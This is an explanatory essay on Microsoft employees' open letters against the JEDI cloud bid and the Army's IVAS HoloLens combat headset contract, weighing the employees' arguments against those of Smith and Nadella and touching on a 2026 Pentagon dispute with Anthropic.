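# Microsoft employees' protests against the JEDI cloud bid and the Army HoloLens contract

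## The two contracts and the two letters

Microsoft employees published two open letters against the company's work for the US military, one in October 2018 and one in February 2019. In the first, anonymous employees urged Microsoft not to bid on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a planned Department of Defense cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. In the second, a group called Microsoft Workers 4 Good demanded that the company cancel a $479 million Army contract for combat headsets based on HoloLens, its augmented reality device. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the work, and the company went ahead with both projects.

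Much of the argument that followed depends on what Microsoft would actually have to supply, and here the contracts had little in common.

### JEDI

Cloud providers rent out storage, computing power and software over the internet from large data centres, so customers need fewer machines of their own. By mid-2018 the Department of Defense had more than 500 separate clouds, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The DOD's JEDI Cloud Program*. The department complained that this fragmentation made data hard to manage across the organisation. In September 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Patrick Shanahan, had called for a faster move to a cloud that the entire department could share.

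JEDI was the contract for that shared cloud. The supplier would provide infrastructure (servers, storage and virtual machines) and platforms on which the department could build and run its own applications. A longer report by the same research service, *The Department of Defense's JEDI Cloud Program*, describes a "general purpose" cloud suitable for most of the department's systems, with separate clouds for special tasks such as email. The Pentagon wanted services comparable to those the supplier already sold to businesses, at comparable prices. The main addition was the handling of classified data. According to Washington Technology's *Just in time for JEDI, Microsoft readies secret cloud* (2018), the winner had to offer services for Secret data six months after the award and for Top Secret data after nine.

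The $10 billion figure for JEDI was a maximum. In its *Enterprise Cloud Fact Sheet*, the Department of Defense objected to descriptions of JEDI as a ten-year, $10 billion deal. The contract ran for two years, with options to extend it by three, three and two more, and the department promised to spend only $1 million. All JEDI spending would go to one company, and most of the public dispute over the contract in 2018 was about that, not ethics. Oracle and IBM both filed formal protests, and IBM complained, in a post quoted in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft staff allegedly pen open letter urging firm to drop bid*, that a single cloud would give attackers a single target. Most observers expected Amazon to win.

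A cloud of this kind has many uses. Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract* mentions faster file transfers, but also automated analysis of surveillance images and mass translation of intercepted documents. Pentagon officials tied the project to "lethality", the military's word for the ability of forces to kill or disable an enemy. John Gibson, then the department's chief management officer, told an industry audience in March 2018, "This program is truly about increasing the lethality of our department." His statement is strong evidence of how the Pentagon's leadership saw the project, but weaker evidence of what any particular Microsoft engineer would build, since the military was largely ordering the same services that Microsoft's commercial customers used.

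### HoloLens and IVAS

HoloLens is a computer worn on the head that lays virtual images over the wearer's real surroundings, such as repair instructions over a broken gadget. The wearer controls the images by hand gestures or voice (Fortune, 2021). Microsoft released the first version, which weighed 1.3 pounds, in 2016 and sold it mainly to organisations. Sales were small, and BNN Bloomberg (2018) cited a figure from that spring of about 50,000 devices. It also reported that the US Army and the Israeli military had already used the headset in training, though not in live combat.

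The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was also meant for combat. It was to be a goggle that places tactical information in a soldier's line of sight. In its solicitation notice of September 2018, *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the Army invited proposals to "accelerate lethal defensive and offensive capabilities" and allowed bidders to use commercial products as components. According to the project documents, the Army also wanted a single platform with which soldiers could "Fight, Rehearse, and Train". Training was therefore part of the purpose, but the Army never presented IVAS as only a training device.

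Microsoft won the competition in November 2018, against Magic Leap and other bidders. Press accounts differ on the day. Fenlon gives 20 November in *'We did not sign up to develop weapons' say Microsoft employees*, while Fleishman (2018), in *Microsoft Wins $480 Million Augmented Reality Army Contract Amid Employee Protests*, gives 28 November, the day the Army posted its award notice. The sum was $479,197,708.33, which some outlets rounded to $480 million. The deal was an "other transaction agreement", which lets the government pay for prototypes outside its ordinary procurement rules.

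For this money the Army expected about 2,550 prototypes over two years. That comes to roughly $188,000 apiece, so most of the money must have been meant for design and engineering and only a small part for finished headsets. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, later set out the four stages, which the Army called capability sets, with the delivery dates as they stood in 2019:

| Capability set | Product | Systems | Delivery |
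|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial HoloLens 2 with a thermal sensor and military mapping software | 50 | March 2019 |
| 2 | Modified commercial headset with tactical radios and GPS | 300 | October 2019 |
| 3 | Rugged military design with low-light and thermal sensors | 600 | June 2020 |
| 4 | Production-ready device | 1,600 | September 2020 |

The first set of headsets for the Army was close to a product a company could buy, but the last was military equipment. Under JEDI, Microsoft would have sold the Pentagon a secured version of an existing cloud service.

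If the prototypes succeeded, the Army could order production from Microsoft without a new competition. Fleishman put the possible purchase at over 100,000 headsets, about twice the number of HoloLens devices then sold worldwide. The November agreement did not commit the Army to buying them.

### From the ICE letter to the letter on JEDI

The first Microsoft protest concerned the company's cloud work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration agency, rather than either contract. Microsoft had promoted this work in a January 2018 blog post, which resurfaced on social media in June, after the Trump administration's "zero tolerance" policy at the Mexican border had separated about 2,000 children from their parents. On 18 June, Microsoft responded that it was "dismayed" by the separations and knew of no use of its products for that purpose.

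About a dozen employees thought this too weak and drafted a letter to Nadella, which they posted on an internal message board on 19 June. *Microsoft Employees Protest Work With ICE, as Tech Industry Mobilizes Over Immigration* (Frenkel, 2018) reported that the letter drew more than 100 signatures within hours; The Daily Dot (2019), citing The Verge, later put the number at about 300. The signers wanted Microsoft to cancel a $19.4 million contract with ICE, be open to a review of its other government contracts, and adopt a policy against working with anyone who violates international human rights law. Microsoft did not cancel the contract, but that evening it released a memo in which Nadella called the border policy "cruel and abusive" and said the company was not working on any project to separate families.

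The employees had a recent example of a successful protest at Google. In April thousands of workers there had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and by June Google had decided not to renew its contract.

Microsoft's leadership decided that same summer to pursue JEDI, as Smith later wrote. The public learned of it indirectly on 9 October, when Julia White, the vice president in charge of marketing Microsoft's Azure cloud, published *Enabling intelligent cloud and intelligent edge solutions for government*. She announced that new data centre regions for Secret data would open by the end of March 2019 and that the company intended to handle Top Secret data too. The post did not name JEDI, but the contract required these capabilities and bids were due within days. White also wrote in an email quoted in the trade publication CRN's *Microsoft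 Upgrades Services To Meet Federal Compliance Standard Ahead Of JEDI Bid*, "We look forward to competing for the JEDI cloud contract." Google had announced the day before that it would not bid, in part because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles.

On Friday 12 October, an open letter under the byline "Employees of Microsoft" appeared on the blogging site Medium. The letter treated White's post as a public declaration that Microsoft would bid, and ended "Microsoft, don't bid on JEDI." In the extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *An open letter to Microsoft*, it also calls for "clear ethical guidelines and meaningful accountability" in deciding which uses of the company's technology are acceptable. The letter asked workers at rival companies to take the same stand.

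The Pentagon moved the deadline for JEDI bids more than once and finally told bidders to deliver their proposals by hand, on DVD, on 12 October. According to FedScoop's *‘Don’t bid on JEDI,’ employees tell Microsoft* (2018), the employees' letter went up just hours after bids were due, and its writers did not say whether they had sent anything to management beforehand. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company had submitted its bid that day. Taken literally, the request not to bid was already moot, although a bidder can withdraw a proposal before the award.

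It is harder to establish who wrote the letter, which carried no names and no number of signers. FedScoop pointed out that nobody had posted under the byline before and nothing on the page linked the account to Microsoft. The company said it could not verify the letter's authenticity, and Computer Weekly called it an alleged letter from staff. The best evidence that Microsoft employees wrote it is a single sentence in The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*, which reported that Medium had confirmed this to the newspaper. The Hill did not report how Medium knew. It seems reasonable to accept that the writers worked at Microsoft, but it is unknown how many there were, and no count supports their statement that "many Microsoft employees" opposed building technology for war.

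Later that month Smith confirmed the bid in a blog post, explained the company's reasons, and said that employees who objected to a project could look for other work inside Microsoft. The Army awarded Microsoft the IVAS contract in November.

### The letter on HoloLens

The second letter, "HoloLens for Good, Not War", appeared on Friday 22 February 2019, two days before Nadella was expected to present a new generation of the headset in Barcelona. A small group of employees wrote it and circulated it on an internal message board. Microsoft Workers 4 Good posted a copy on Twitter with a link for other employees to sign. The published text was addressed to Nadella and Smith and signed only "Microsoft Workers".

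Its origin was nevertheless much less doubtful than that of the JEDI letter. The Washington Post had verified it, as GeekWire noted, and Microsoft's spokespeople responded to it as feedback from employees without questioning where it came from. BuzzFeed News printed the full text in *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*. It contains three demands:

1. Microsoft should cancel the IVAS contract.
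2. It should stop developing weapons technologies of any kind, and draft a public acceptable use policy (a supplier's rules on what customers may not do with its products) that makes this commitment clear.
3. It should appoint an independent, external ethics review board, with the power to enforce that policy and to confirm in public whether the company complies with it.

Only the first of these demands concerned the Army headset alone. The second would have bound Microsoft in all future business, and the third would have given people outside the company authority over its contracts. Microsoft already had an internal AI ethics committee, Aether, but the employees considered it too opaque and too weak for that role. The employees did not mention JEDI, and none of their demands would clearly have stopped Microsoft from selling the military ordinary software or cloud storage.

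More than 50 employees had signed the letter when the first news reports came out on 22 February. About five hours after releasing it, the organisers announced on Twitter that more than 100 had signed. By 26 February they were claiming more than 250, the figure given in Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’* (2019).

Microsoft then employed over 130,000 people, so the 250 signers were about 0.2% of the staff. A similar share had signed the ICE letter. Both totals were far below the thousands who signed at Google. The signatures are not evidence that the workforce as a whole had turned against military contracts, or that the remaining employees approved of IVAS. The last count dates from four days after publication, many employees may never have seen the letter, and some who agreed with it may have been unwilling to sign a public attack on their employer.

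## The employees' case: weapons work and a say in how work is used

The small number of signatures doesn't affect whether the employees' arguments were sound. In the JEDI letter, they objected to what a customer would do with a service Microsoft already sold, while in the HoloLens letter they objected to what Microsoft itself would make.

### JEDI: lethality, secrecy and the AI principles

The case against the JEDI bid runs roughly as follows:

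1. The purpose of JEDI is to make the US military more lethal.
2. The project is so secret that Microsoft's workers cannot know what they would be building.
3. Microsoft has published ethical principles for AI, which rule out such work, at least without an ethics review.
4. Microsoft would therefore betray its principles by bidding.

Behind this lies a moral belief that the employees stated without defending, namely that nobody should use what they build "for waging war".

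The claim about lethality rests on John Gibson's remark to the industry audience, and the employees quoted only half of the sentence. According to Ferdinando (2018), who covered the event for the Pentagon's news service, Gibson went on, "and providing the best resources to our men and women in uniform". The phrase was also a stock one that an official might have attached to almost any project. A report from US Central Command (CENTCOM) listed "increasing lethality" as one of three aims in the National Defense Strategy, along with strengthening alliances and reforming business practices.

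Still, Gibson chose to present the computing contract as a way to increase lethality rather than as a reform of business practices. In April 2018 Gibson told reporters that lethality was the defense secretary's first priority and added, "We see this effort as doing just that", according to the Department of Defense's *Cloud Data to Give Warfighters Edge to ‘Dominate’ in Battlefield*. Later statements confirm that the employees understood Gibson correctly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cloud Strategy* (2018), released two months after the letter, required the cloud to serve "improving military lethality" at all times. In August 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said, "For AI across DOD, enterprise cloud is existential", as reported by Cronk (2019) in *DOD Cloud Has Leading Uses For Warfighter, Officials Say*. Shanahan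 added that military equipment linked to JEDI could keep executing missions even with its connection disrupted.

The objection that the same cloud would carry payroll and logistics is harder to answer. The strategy meant JEDI for business needs as well as warfighting, and some of its benefits had nothing to do with combat. For example, the department could stop buying enough hardware for peak demand and leaving it idle most of the time. An engineer who improved Microsoft's cloud storage would help with payroll as much as with targeting.

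The employees could rightly reply that a system's use for payroll does not offset its use for targeting. But a rule against supplying anything that helps to wage war would also end sales that the employees did not ask Microsoft to stop. The military already used Microsoft's technology on bases, ships and aircraft, as the company pointed out in its October 2018 blog post.

A narrower version of the argument holds up. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the employees asked what Microsoft's principles were regarding "the violent application of powerful A.I. technology". On this reading, Microsoft can sell the Pentagon storage, but it should decide which uses of AI are acceptable before providing a platform for military AI. Shanahan's remarks support this version, since he said the military could not have AI on a large scale without such a cloud.

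The employees also objected to the secrecy, writing that it was "nearly impossible to know what we as workers would be building". Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, because the Pentagon had published a draft request for proposals in March 2018, seven months before the letter. But outsiders could not know which applications the military would run on the cloud, since some would be classified and the department had yet to build others. The employees put the complaint better when they wrote, in a sentence quoted by The Hill, that the average employee could not tell whether "they are writing code that is intended to harm and surveil". Cloud engineers are in much the same position with any customer, but few customers announce a lethal purpose. Microsoft also could not have told staff without security clearances about the classified uses.

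The charge of betrayal is the weakest part of the case, because Microsoft had not adopted a ban on AI weapons. In *The Future Computed*, published earlier in 2018, Microsoft said AI should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. None of these principles excludes weapons. A targeting system could be reliable and secure, with a commander accountable for its use, and still kill people. Google's principles did exclude AI weapons, and the Microsoft employees wanted a set modelled on them, according to Washington Technology's *JEDI bid draws ire of Microsoft employees*.

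The employees' complaint about procedure was stronger. They argued that, under *The Future Computed*, JEDI should go before the Aether committee, according to CRN's *Employees To Microsoft*. If Microsoft bid without that review, it ignored a process it had advertised. Smith's blog post defending the bid did not mention Aether.

### IVAS: where weapons development begins

In the February letter, employees distinguished weapons development from other military work, which the October letter had not done. They accepted that Microsoft had long licensed technology to the military, but wrote, in the text printed by BuzzFeed News, that the company "has never crossed the line into weapons development". They argued that it had now done so with IVAS, because the system "is designed to help people kill". This argument is right only if Microsoft built or adapted the product for that purpose and helping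 people kill is its intended function.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, took no part in the employees' dispute, so its description of IVAS is useful evidence of what the system was meant to do. DOT&E reported that the Army wanted a system "to increase soldier lethality". The soldier wore a see-through display and carried a small computer, a radio and three batteries. Thermal and low-light sensors helped the soldier see at night, and a compass and mapping software helped with navigation. The radio passed data between soldiers in the same company, and a separate wireless link sent the picture from the soldier's rifle sight to the display.

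Firefighters could use most of this equipment, but they would have no use for the rifle link, which let a soldier aim without putting an eye to the sight. C4ISRNET's *Army’s mixed reality device nears fielding with final testing in 2024* described a demonstration in which shooters used the weapon camera to fire around obstacles from under cover. According to DOT&E, the Army's mission for the whole system included helping soldiers "detect, identify, and engage the enemy with direct fires", that is, shoot at enemies they can see.

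Microsoft itself adapted HoloLens for soldiers. *U.S. Army to use HoloLens technology in high-tech headsets for soldiers*, which the company published in 2021, describes how it sent engineers to week-long boot camps at an Army base. At first, nobody had considered that a soldier needs room to brace a rifle against the cheek, and soldiers' feedback went into the redesign. The company wrote that the device would use HoloLens technology "for a whole new purpose".

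Smith (2021) offered the Senate a different comparison in *Strengthening the Role of Digital Technology in Defending the Nation*. He likened digital defence technology to the jeep, which manufacturers adapted from commercial car parts, rather than the jet, which the military had first. This is a fair account of where HoloLens came from, but it does not settle what IVAS was for, since a jeep made from commercial parts can still carry a machine gun.

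IVAS was not itself a weapon in the ordinary sense, since a headset does not injure anyone and the rifle sight was a separate Army product. But the employees' other phrase, "weapons technology", describes it well. International lawyers have a similar difficulty in deciding which new equipment a state must review before using it in war. An article published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) argues that this duty now extends to items "other than weapons" that are intended to cause harm indirectly. This supports the substance of the employees' objection more than their use of the word "weapon".

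The line is easier to judge when applied to several products. The medics' headset below is hypothetical.

| Product | Adapted for the military? | Intended to help people kill? | Weapons development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows on a base | No | No | No |
| JEDI storage | Mainly for classified data | No, though some uses may be lethal | No |
| HoloLens for training | Little or not at all | Indirectly | Doubtful |
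| Headset for medics | Yes | No | No |
| Headset linked to a rifle sight | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who accepts only the February argument therefore has no objection to Microsoft storing military data under JEDI, but would object if its engineers wrote software to pick out targets and ran it on that cloud.

Training is the difficult case, because a drill that teaches a soldier to shoot better also helps people kill later. The employees did not count the Army's earlier training with HoloLens as crossing the line. Microsoft could not have avoided the problem by supplying IVAS only for training, because the Army wanted a single device for training and fighting.

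The employees also claimed that IVAS would turn war into a "video game" and distance soldiers from bloodshed, though their argument does not depend on this. They gave no evidence for the claim, and it is not obviously true, because the Army meant the headset for infantry in close combat, who would see the enemy through a transparent display, often at short range.

A more serious objection is that helping soldiers see better saves lives. David Marra, Microsoft's programme director for IVAS, predicted "a marked reduction in friendly fire". Smith described a hostage rescue in which the headset would recognise the hostages' faces and identify friendly forces. Even Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who attacked Microsoft's defence of the contract, conceded in *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (Opinio Juris, 2019) that IVAS might help soldiers tell combatants from civilians.

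The benefit is more plausible for soldiers than for civilians. IVAS could show soldiers where their comrades were because the comrades' equipment transmitted their positions. Civilians carry no such equipment, so soldiers would have to recognise them by sight, and in a 2022 test soldiers complained that they could not tell friend from foe with the headset, according to DOT&E. Even if the system did everything its makers hoped, it would still be weapons technology, because firing from behind cover both protects the soldier and helps to kill the enemy. The objection is really to the belief that Microsoft should never do such work. The employees wrote only that "Intent to harm is not an acceptable use of our technology", which will not persuade anyone who thinks that some wars are just and that soldiers should fight them with good equipment.

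### "Someone else will build it"

Another reply to both letters is that refusing would achieve nothing, because a competitor would take the work. The employees had anticipated this in October, when they wrote, "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position," and asked workers at any such competitor to refuse as well. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* printed the passage.

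The objection was good as a prediction about JEDI. If Microsoft had withdrawn in October 2018, the Pentagon would very probably still have had Amazon as a supplier, perhaps on slightly worse terms.

The employees' answer is stronger as a point about what happens when everyone reasons this way. If Amazon's staff excuse themselves because Microsoft would do the work, and Microsoft's staff excuse themselves because Amazon would, then both companies are willing and nobody feels responsible. The excuse disappears if workers at every capable supplier refuse. That was conceivable, since Google had just dropped out, partly for ethical reasons, but Amazon stayed in. An older moral point is that a person may decline to take part in a wrong even if it will happen anyway. Refusing to drive a getaway car is not a mistake just because another driver is available. This point only helps the employees if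 the work is wrong, which they still had to show.

Microsoft looked harder to replace on IVAS. In its own account, "Nothing like it existed", and an Army adviser credited the company with working out what the Army's idea would look like in practice. Refusing the work might at least have delayed it. But Magic Leap, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin had also competed for the contract, according to Gizmodo. NTSA's *The 24 Programs the Army Promised to Expedite* (2023) describes another Army goggle with thermal sensors, augmented reality and a link to the same family of rifle sights. In April 2025, after Microsoft had spent more than six years developing the system, the Army approved the transfer of the IVAS contract to Anduril, a defence technology company.

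### Three meanings of "a say"

"We demand a say in how our work is used," the employees wrote in February. This could mean that Microsoft must tell employees what their work is for, that each employee may refuse work they object to, or that employees together may stop the company from doing it. Informing employees would demand the least of Microsoft, except where the customer's secrets are involved. Individual refusal restricts nobody else, though the company may have to find a replacement. A collective veto would also bind colleagues who don't object to the work.

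Employees tried to exercise a collective veto when they urged Microsoft not to bid on JEDI and later demanded that it cancel IVAS. Ending all weapons development would have extended that veto to future projects, and a public acceptable use policy would also have told engineers which uses the company excluded. The demand for an external ethics board fits less well, because the board would have given the decision to outsiders rather than employees. None of the February demands was for an individual right to refuse. Microsoft already offered objectors a move to another team, but the employees replied that this was little use to people who did not know what their work was for.

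The veto is hard to justify as "a say" because the signers had no mandate from the rest of the staff, and a colleague who wanted to work on IVAS had as good a claim to be heard. The signers could argue instead that weapons work is wrong however many employees favour it, but a right to a say would not strengthen that argument.

The engineers who built HoloLens before the Army contract existed are the most difficult case. According to the letter, they thought they were helping people design buildings, learn surgery or play the piano. Microsoft could not have told them about a contract that nobody had yet signed, and moving to another team would not take back the code they had written. They would need either a promise about future uses before they started work or a veto afterwards. Their situation is the best argument in the letter for an acceptable use policy.

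The employees' argument for a say in how their work is used has limits. Employees generally give up control of what they make for an employer, and military interest in HoloLens was no great surprise once armies were training with it. The letter also overstates the engineers' guilt in calling them "implicated as war profiteers", since they neither knew of nor intended the use in combat. They did lose the chance to decide on that use, but it is unclear how many of them minded, as Gizmodo could not establish whether any of the signers had worked on HoloLens.

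### Why Aether was not enough

Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith founded Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", in 2016. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, the committee brought together people from technology, ethics, law and policy to recommend how the company should develop and sell AI.

In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" that needed review before deployment. They covered AI products whose use or misuse had a significant probability of causing serious physical or psychological injury, damaging a person's legal position or life opportunities, or infringing human rights. Some reviews led Microsoft to turn down or limit a customer's project. The company moved the reviews to a new Office of Responsible AI in 2019.

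Injury is an intended result of infantry combat, so any AI functions in IVAS seem to qualify for review, though plain storage under JEDI probably would not.

Packt reported that in October 2018 the employees wanted Aether to review Microsoft's cloud products, although they called it "an opaque ethics body". By February they wanted an external board instead. Their complaint about opacity was fair. Gizmodo described Aether as a group of top executives applying tenets that most employees apparently did not know, and Microsoft declined to comment on how the group operated.

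The employees also complained that Aether was "clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development, as the IVAS contract demonstrates". The contract alone is weaker evidence than they claimed, because Aether may never have seen it, may have approved it, or may have objected and been overruled. Preventing weapons development was also not Aether's job. Its criteria required a review of dangerous uses but did not forbid them, and it advised the senior leaders, including Smith, who made the decisions. The employees were right that such a committee could not give them a ban, but an external board could not have done so either unless Microsoft first adopted a policy against weapons for it to enforce.

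## Microsoft's case: elected institutions, engagement and the choice to change teams

Smith and Nadella answered employees' questions about military work at a monthly staff meeting on 25 October 2018. The next day Smith published Microsoft's reasons in *Technology and the US military*. He argued that the people who defend the United States should have its best technology and that Microsoft should use its voice on the ethics of AI in war. He also said that employees who disagreed could move to other work. In February 2019 Nadella added that Microsoft would not withhold technology from elected institutions.

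Microsoft's official reply to the HoloLens letter, which GeekWire printed in full, referred readers to the October post. It added little except that the Department of Defense, which Microsoft had promised to supply, includes the Army. But Smith had written the post to defend JEDI, a month before Microsoft won the Army contract. He mentioned augmented reality once, among the technologies that raise new ethical questions, and did not discuss whether making combat equipment differs from selling cloud services. Neither the reply nor the post directly answered the employees' main complaint in February, that Microsoft had begun to develop weapons.

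### The best technology for the country's defenders

Smith first argued that the US military should have the best technology available, including Microsoft's, because everyone who lives in the country depends on its defence. He said that its members risk their lives for others, have fought in just wars, and help after hurricanes and earthquakes. He conceded that the military does not have "an unblemished track record", but the wars he chose as examples were the Civil War and the Second World War.

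An obvious objection is that Microsoft cannot limit its military sales to wars that are just. Smith came close to raising it at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 1 December 2018, when he described an email from an employee who had grown up in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999. The employee needed to think through the company's reasons for military work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft will give the U.S. military access* (2018), Smith said he understood the hesitation but mentioned no resulting change of policy. Someone who has lived through an American air campaign can accept that the United States needs armed forces and still not want to help equip another campaign.

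The best reply is that politicians, not soldiers, choose wars. Soldiers in a mistaken war are still in danger, and giving them poor equipment would not make the war more just. This is a good argument for supplying body armour, field medicine and secure email. It is weaker for equipment that makes soldiers more lethal, because that equipment harms people on the other side, who should not be harmed in an unjust war. The argument supports a strong presumption in favour of supplying the military, but not a promise to supply anything it wants.

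Smith nevertheless made something like that promise. In October he had offered the military "the best technology that we create", but at the December forum he offered "all the technology we create. Full stop." He may only have meant to reassure an audience of defence officials after Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. Taken literally, the December wording means Microsoft could not refuse the Pentagon any product for any use.

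The argument also applies mainly to Americans. The signers of the HoloLens letter called themselves "a global coalition of Microsoft workers" and objected to helping "one country's government". Smith acknowledged in his post that Microsoft had customers and responsibilities around the world, but wrote only that the company would work through the issues in other countries. An engineer in another country has no special duty to American defence, and Smith offered such an engineer a transfer but no reason to support the work.

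### Engagement and the supplier's voice

Smith's second argument was that Microsoft should stay in the military market to keep its part in the conversation about new technology, including whether weapons should act autonomously. He argued that governments would answer such questions badly if the people who understand the technology "withdraw from the conversation". In an interview in Lisbon that November, he told Versano and Heath that Microsoft would be "more persuasive if we're engaged than if we withdraw".

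Smith's argument is weak where it assumes that a company leaving the defence market must also leave "the public debate", since joining that debate doesn't require a defence contract. Microsoft had sued the federal government several times over surveillance and immigration, as Versano and Heath noted. These lawsuits show that a supplier can publicly oppose its customer, but a company without government contracts could have sued too.

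A supplier gets private access that a campaigner does not. A 2026 dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how useful that access may be. The department was already using Claude and wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with an under secretary, and met the secretary, Pete Hegseth, in February.

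The access did not change the department's position. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He then gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. Anthropic also could not directly see how the military used its model, so being a supplier does not guarantee the inside knowledge that is supposed to make a supplier worth hearing.

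Much of a supplier's influence comes from the possibility that it will refuse. Microsoft gave up most of that influence when it promised the military everything it made, and kept only its expertise. Expertise can matter, and the Pentagon may listen more readily to a company it trusts, but Smith offered little evidence that this had happened. In his 2021 Senate testimony, he praised the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, which hold military personnel responsible for the AI they use. He credited the recommendations of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, and did not claim that Microsoft's contracts had helped bring the principles about.

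Microsoft can therefore reasonably hope to gain influence through engagement. That hope is a reason to keep talking to the military, but it does not show that a particular contract, such as the one for IVAS, is worth accepting to maintain that dialogue.

### Talent mobility

Smith presented talent mobility as a matter of respect. Microsoft did not expect every employee to support every position it took, and some were citizens of other countries. Anyone who wanted to work on a different project or team, "for whatever reason", could look for one with help from human resources. The policy was generous in not requiring employees to prove a conscientious objection, but Smith wrote only that the company "often" had open jobs and did not promise that an objector would find a suitable one.

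The policy seems to have worked for IVAS itself. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft had recruited an "all-volunteer" team for the project. If so, no engineer was forced to adapt the headset for combat, which is a real answer to the employees' statement that they "did not sign up to develop weapons".

Engineers who had already built HoloLens could not undo that work by changing teams. The first Army headsets were close to the commercial HoloLens 2, so an engineer who stayed on that product to help surgeons was also improving something soldiers would wear. To avoid this, the engineer would have had to leave HoloLens altogether and give up the work they wanted to do.

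Microsoft could reply that conscience concerns a person's own acts. A country that exempts conscientious objectors from fighting does not give them a veto over the war, and someone who designs a truck in good faith is not to blame when an army buys it. This is persuasive for work that employees finished before they knew of any military use, but less so for work on a shared product after they find out. Employees need to learn of the new use early enough to decide whether to continue. The February letter asked Microsoft to tell engineers more about what their work was for. The company's statement did not address the request and said only that employees had "many avenues for their voices to be heard".

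Smith also said that few employees wanted to leave. He told the Senate that when Microsoft explained the military's ethical traditions and the company's own commitments, employees "almost uniformly" did not object. "They applaud," he said. "Literally." The small number of signatures on the letters fits this account, but Smith cited no survey. Applause is poor evidence of what a workforce thinks, because employees who disagree have little reason to say so in front of the company's president.

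### Institutions "elected in democracies"

Nadella defended the Army contract in an interview with CNN Business in Barcelona on 25 February 2019. He said Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He added that the decision was not about "arbitrary action by a single company" or about "50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people in a company".

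These remarks contain two different claims. The first is that a company should defer to voters and supply what their elected government's military asks for. The second, weaker claim is that one firm, or its staff, should not decide alone what a democracy's military may have.

A company that declines a government contract is not defying the electorate if the government has not used a legal power to compel the sale. The Army's notice for IVAS was an invitation to bid, which any company could ignore. A democracy can compel a supplier by law, and Hegseth threatened to use one such law, the Defense Production Act, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions.

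The claim about a single firm is more plausible. Nobody elected Microsoft's executives or its engineers, and if a company controlled something the military could not get elsewhere, its refusal would in effect set defence policy. But the Army had other bidders for IVAS, and accepting the contract was also a single company's choice. Nadella called it "a principled decision", and if 100,000 employees should not make it, it is not clear why a few executives should. The claim is a reason to leave weapons policy to public institutions, but it does not settle which contracts a company should sign.

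The argument has more force against a supplier that interferes with technology the military already relies on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued against Anthropic in 2026 that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology may create an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A company that declines to bid creates no such risk.

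The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller attacked Nadella's defence in Opinio Juris the day after the interview. He first objected to the word "withhold", because a company can withhold only what it already has, and Microsoft was developing new technology for the Army to make soldiers more lethal. Smith's later testimony supports Heller on this. Smith recommended that the government buy commercial technology where it is good enough, add security where necessary, and adapt it through "additional product development of the sort illustrated by the IVAS". Nadella's sentence fits JEDI, which needed only commercial technology with added security, much better than it fits the headset he was defending.

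Heller also objected to what he called the "democratic excuse". He argued that scientists must consider how an elected government may use their work, because "Even great democracies do terrible things." One of his examples was Louis Fieser, who developed napalm. Heller wrote that Fieser had meant it for flamethrowers, but that the military soon dropped it on cities and killed more Japanese people with it than with the atomic bomb. The other was Robert Oppenheimer, who told doubting colleagues on the Manhattan Project that the use of the bomb was a matter for statesmen and the military, and later regretted his part in it.

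Heller said he was not comparing IVAS to the atomic bomb. He allowed that Microsoft might decide, after reflection, that the headset's benefits, including possible benefits to civilians, outweighed its harms. He objected that Nadella had offered the customer's democratic character in place of that reflection. Microsoft had said three days earlier that it had given the issue "careful consideration", but it did not say what it had considered.

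Smith had a better answer to Heller than Nadella did. In his October post he pointed out that civilians control the American military through the executive branch, Congress and the courts, and that laws and public policies on weapons had "repeatedly" proved vital. On this view, democracies can notice and correct their own wrongs in ways that a company's management cannot. This is a good reason to trust an elected government more than a dictatorship and perhaps more than Microsoft's management.

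Civilian control of the military is not a reason for a supplier to stop asking what its product will do. The United States also had a president, a Congress and courts when it dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945. Courts especially hesitate to supervise the military. In April 2026 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, partly to avoid "judicial management" of how the department obtained AI in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Civilian control makes the military less likely to misuse a weapon, but Microsoft still chose to help make one for the Army.

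### Facial recognition

Seven weeks after Nadella's interview, Smith revealed that Microsoft had withheld technology from a public body in a democracy. A California law enforcement agency had wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of anyone they stopped. Microsoft concluded that the police would wrongly hold women and minorities more often, because developers had trained the AI mostly on pictures of white people and men. "We said this technology is not your answer," Smith recalled (Claims Journal, 2019).

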